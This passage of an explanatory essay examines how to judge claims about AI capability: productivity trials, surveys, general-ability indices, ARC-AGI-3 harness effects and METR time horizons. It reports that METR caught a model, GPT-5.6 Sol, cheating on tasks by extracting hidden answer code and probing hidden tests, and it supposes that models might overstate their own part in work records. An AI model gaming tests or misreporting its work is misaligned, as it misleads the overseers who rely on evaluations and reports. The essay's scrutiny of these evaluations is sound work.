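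| Developers' forecast, first trial | −24% | |
| Developers' estimate afterwards, first trial | −20% | |
| Measured, first trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Measured, follow-up, original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Measured, follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals in the follow-up include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Suppose a developer's tasks would all take equally long without AI, and AI cuts the time by 10% on half of them and by 60% on the other half. Her average saving is 35%, but if she submits only the first half, the trial will find 10%.

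METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much more. The original trial is therefore a poor guide to the effect of current tools. Its finding about impressions may be more likely to hold today, since people still have to imagine how the work would have gone without AI.

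People's estimates have meanwhile grown. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. Gains in speed and value can differ because AI makes some unimportant tasks quick enough to be worth doing. A researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the usual time, even though the project hardly needs one.

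Respondents also put the gain in value for March 2025 at about 1.3 times. The first trial was under way that month and found a slowdown, but it studied different people and measured time instead of value, so the two results don't strictly conflict. Other reasons for caution are that only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and that METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents also claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could compare two of these claims with published work and was confident that both were exaggerated.

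### Claims that preferences can support

Some developers turned down paid work because it meant working without AI. Their refusal is good evidence of how much they like using it, even if the tools slowed them down. People's preferences are the most direct evidence of their satisfaction, and benchmark results and expert opinion can't override that evidence.

The same is true of tone. If a company wants to know whether its customers find a new assistant more courteous than the old one, it can ask them to compare unlabeled answers from both. It should use its own customers and requests they would really make, because a public arena may attract people with different tastes. Asking them again after a month of use would help catch agreeableness that pleases people at first but annoys them later.

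Preferences are also the right evidence for choosing between answers that are all acceptable. A hospital that needs a leaflet on preparing for an operation could have its doctors reject any draft with a medical error, then let patients choose among the rest. The votes would show which leaflet patients like best, and patients wouldn't have to judge medical accuracy.

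## Claims of general competence

Many claims about AI systems cover far more than one job. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), for example, usually means AI that can learn and reason as broadly as a person. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may one day date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

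Someone who calls a system generally competent may mean that it scores highly on many tests, that one underlying ability produces those scores, or that it can do unfamiliar work. Any of these can be true without the others. Suppose a developer trains a system separately on fifty tests until it does well on all of them. There may be no single ability behind its high scores, and it may fail a fifty-first test. A system with a strong general ability could also do badly at unfamiliar work if its software kept deleting its notes.

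### One number from many tests

A plain average of test scores is fair only if every system took the same tests, and new models rarely take the old ones. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index gets around this by treating each benchmark much as item response theory treats an exam question. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which is how sharply scores rise with ability. The expected score is

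score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A program searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. The formula resembles the one arenas use, with benchmarks in place of rival models.

With a slope of 1, a model of ability 2 should score 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 1 and 12% on one of difficulty 4. A model of ability 3 should score 88% and 27% on the same benchmarks. If the weaker model took only the easy benchmark and the stronger model took only the hard one, the index can still compare them, as long as enough other models took both.

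The program will produce a number for every model whether or not one ability explains the scores. A model that gets 90% on coding and 50% on law can have the same index value as a model with the reverse scores, so the index would be little help to a law firm choosing between them.

An index score can also stay the same while results on individual tests change greatly. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it replaced. Astra was better at long knowledge-work tasks, and its hallucination rate on one test fell from 92% to 51%, but it was worse at banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. With different weights, the same results could have raised or lowered the index score. Artificial Analysis released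 a new version of the index the next day, with harder tasks and more private tests.

### What a common factor shows

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Factor analysis models such correlations using a few hidden quantities, called factors. It treats each test score as a weighted sum of the factors plus an error, and a test's weight on a factor is its loading. Researchers may interpret a factor with high loadings on nearly every test as general ability. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac found a factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variance in the scores of 591 models and named it "Artificial General Ability".

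But a common factor can appear where there is no common ability. Suppose models have three unrelated skills, reading, arithmetic and memory, and each of three tests depends equally on a different pair of them. Any two tests share one of their two skills, so their scores have a correlation of 0.5. A single factor with a loading of about 0.71 on every test reproduces these correlations, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5, even though no skill contributes to all three tests.

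Scores on different tests can also rise together because something else affects them all. Among children aged five to fifteen, those who are better at arithmetic are usually better at reading too, largely because they are older. Size may have a similar effect among language models, since models with more parameters tend to do better at almost everything.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, Kearns (2026) tried to separate models' size from their ability. Kearns used the scores of 4,395 models from a public leaderboard on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score expected from each model's size. Size therefore accounted for part of the tendency of models that do well on one task to do well on others, but much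 of that tendency remained.

A standard factor analysis of these scores produced one dominant factor. Of the 19 tasks, 15 loaded more heavily on it than on any other factor, and model size accounted for about 47% of its variation. Kearns argues that this factor is mostly a stand-in for model size and that general ability, as Ilić and Gignac describe it, is an illusion.

Kearns's own model differs from the standard one by including size as an influence on the abilities and by letting scores follow an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line, since no score can exceed 100%. With both changes, the dominant factor splits into two factors of similar importance. The thesis also reports the results of using the curve alone.

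| Analysis | Share of common variance, largest factor | Second largest |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, size left out | 72% | 16% |
| S-shaped curve, size left out | 41% | 37% |
| S-shaped curve, size included | 41% | 36% |

The curve alone splits the dominant factor, and adding size hardly changes the result. The general factor's apparent dominance therefore depends on an assumption about the shape of the curve, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on any single percentage. These data don't show that the general factor came from ignoring size. Including size improved the balance between fit and simplicity, although the fit itself got slightly worse.

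Kearns also tested whether the new model's abilities predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. They predicted scores better than an earlier method did on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the average improvement was well within the range of chance (p = 0.64), and about 70% of that improvement came from one task.

Even a factor that closely tracked model size could reflect a real ability. Fifteen-year-olds read better than five-year-olds, and the difference in ability is real even though age explains it. A common factor supports the modest prediction that a model that does well on most tests in a collection will probably do well on another test of the same kind. BIG-Bench Hard consists of contrived questions with fixed answers, so its factors can't be used to predict how well a model will do a job that looks nothing like those questions.

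### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize, tests systems on unfamiliar tasks more directly. It consists of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out by experimenting what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve every game. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people. To set the human baseline, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level.

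GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of that failure to the harness. ARC Prize's standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI built a version that kept the reasoning and summarised long histories (which it calls compaction). With this version, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

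When Astra came out, ARC Prize tested it both ways on games that aren't public. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize gives scores for six levels of reasoning effort. The table includes four of them, with costs rounded to the nearest $1,000. The Provider Adapter is a harness that uses the developer's own memory-management features.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
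|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra's 62.7% can be compared with other models' scores because every developer's model gets the same minimal interface. It is about eight times Sol's 7.8%. The score also shows that Astra can learn many unfamiliar games even when it has to decide for itself what to write down.

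The 99.9% score supports the claim that Astra can solve practically all of these games with OpenAI's memory features. Sol's 7.8% came from a different harness, so comparing the two scores, as TNW admits its launch coverage did, credits Astra with gains that came partly from the harness.

OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated the benchmark, leaving no room to improve. It can fairly say that it uses the settings behind the 99.9% score in its own products. ARC Prize agrees that Astra is a major advance, but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and much real work has neither. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

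TNW argues that an assembled system scored the 99.9%, while the product on sale is a model. ARC Prize did test an assembled system, but customers can switch on the same features, so the higher figure is more useful to them. Live Science reports sceptics' complaint that rival developers can't use the adapter. According to TNW, the adapter relies on documented features that any developer can call, although features built for OpenAI's models don't help a rival's model.

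A more serious doubt is whether the 99.9% distinguishes Astra from other models. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, says its harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and a harness can contain help that the test's designers wouldn't allow. If the claim holds up, an older model can also score nearly perfectly, so Astra's score can't show that it is the more capable of the two.

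Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, accuse OpenAI of "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests under different conditions until the numbers improve. According to TNW, *Fortune* found that OpenAI altered five published figures after the launch. The published hallucination rate for Astra, for example, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. This is a reason for caution about OpenAI's own figures, but ARC Prize ran the ARC-AGI-3 tests itself and published the results for every effort level.

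Astra also beat the human baseline on efficiency, using fewer actions on 96% of levels at maximum effort with the adapter. The people in the baseline were not selected for skill at puzzles and attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, so the result compares Astra with ordinary beginners. Beginners are a sensible standard for a test of learning, but the result doesn't show how Astra would compare with people who had practised.

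The games may also become more familiar to later models. The tested games were private, but 25 similar ones are public, and a developer could train a model on many more of the same type. A later model might then do well because it has practised this kind of game, which would be weaker evidence that it can learn something new. Astra's result on the Artificial Analysis index was already flat despite its huge gain at unfamiliar games, so a gain at such games needn't come with a gain everywhere else.

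### METR's time horizon

METR tries to put very different tasks on one scale by measuring how long each takes a skilled person. The original study combined three sets of software tasks, from one-step jobs lasting a few seconds to research problems on which experts can make progress in eight hours, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. METR runs a model on the tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In one form, the curve is

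chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. A 12-hour horizon therefore means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person 12 hours. The model itself may finish much sooner.

A horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. These two figures imply that b is about 0.58, so each doubling of a task's length divides the odds of success by 1.5. If the curve also held for shorter tasks, the horizon at 95% success would be about two minutes. This is an extrapolation, but it shows why a user who can't check the work shouldn't rely on the 50% figure.

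The success rate also affects comparisons between models. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Opus 4.5's horizon was therefore more than twice as long as GPT-5's at 50%, but 8% longer at 80%.

Long time horizons are also hard to measure. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's task set has few very long tasks and that METR often had to guess how long those would take a person. Lee (2026) adds in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that fitting the curve used for the estimate requires tasks the model can't do. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little evidence about the limit of its ability.

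The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on a scoring decision. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it included code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests.

| How METR counted cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
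|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure measures what Sol achieved within the rules, but Sol may have been able to do some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success treats the shortcuts as ability. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several long tasks, and the resulting estimate has an upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Its judgment that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models was based partly on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI.

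METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds in its full title that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult. A precise figure for a current model's horizon should therefore come with its interval and scoring rule.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that we can learn almost nothing from METR's time-horizon benchmark about whether AI will replace workers. He draws on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. METR's tasks can all be scored by a program, none involves other agents, and few limit resources or penalize a single mistake. Because of these differences, we can't infer job replacement directly from time horizons, but longer horizons are still evidence that newer models can complete longer tasks of this type.

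### From test tasks to real work

OpenAI has published figures on how often its agents complete internal research tasks. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

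If we treat those groups as three-hour and six-hour tasks and extend the trend a little, the success rate reaches 50% for tasks of about 2.4 hours. METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, an older model from another company. Naam uses data like this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing.

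The size of the gap is uncertain because the two sources may judge success and human working time differently. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If they now delegate harder ones, the success rate will understate the progress. A general success rate is also a poor guide to any particular job. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

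METR has also tried a test closer to open-ended research. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and by March 2026 they had made most of the easy gains. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve on the volunteers' work. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, people spend roughly $2,500 on each 1% improvement. GPT-5.5 achieved an improvement of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, though many weren't very original.

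AI agents can do the technical work of research without producing research that experts accept. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues published a second paper, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in which agents running on Opus 4.8 worked on the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written those papers rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

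Two rejections can't establish a failure rate, because by the formula for repeated failures they are compatible with a true success rate as high as 78%. The original authors may also have been unusually demanding judges of work on their own questions. But the cases show that an agent can write and run everything a study needs and still not produce a convincing study.

A similar gap appears in software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised developers' coding activity by up to 180% but their releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. A release also requires people to decide what to build, review the code and fix what breaks. If those steps take as long as before, faster coding produces a much smaller gain in finished software. The downloads suggest that users gained even less, although people may take time to find new software.

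Benchmarks also usually state the task more clearly than users do. When GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026, the blogger thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model could solve extremely hard problems but often misjudged what the user wanted. He reports that most of the feedback was negative. One blogger's summary of reactions is weak evidence of how common this problem is, but it describes a problem that well-specified questions would not detect.

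### Developers measuring themselves

Some of the strongest recent claims come from companies assessing their own systems. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude, under human supervision, "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings.

The correction for an imperfect checker shows that false positives can't explain the rise if the same raters made both measurements with the same error rates, because false positives can have added at most about one percentage point in February. The rise would be misleading if those error rates changed. For example, newer models may keep the records of their own work and overstate their part in it. People outside the company could test this by rating a random sample of the same work without seeing the models' ratings.

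From August to October 2026, METR had access to Anthropic's internal data, unreleased models' results and interviews with staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called that number very uncertain. Anthropic's employees had estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence.

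METR's conclusion is better evidence than a company's rating of itself, because METR could question the staff and reject their estimates. But it rests partly on Anthropic's own combined index, which may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic also had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so readers can't check how the conclusion follows from the data.

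Shorter evaluations come with similar conditions. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5, although METR (2026) approved the final text. OpenAI had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says this changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information. METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.
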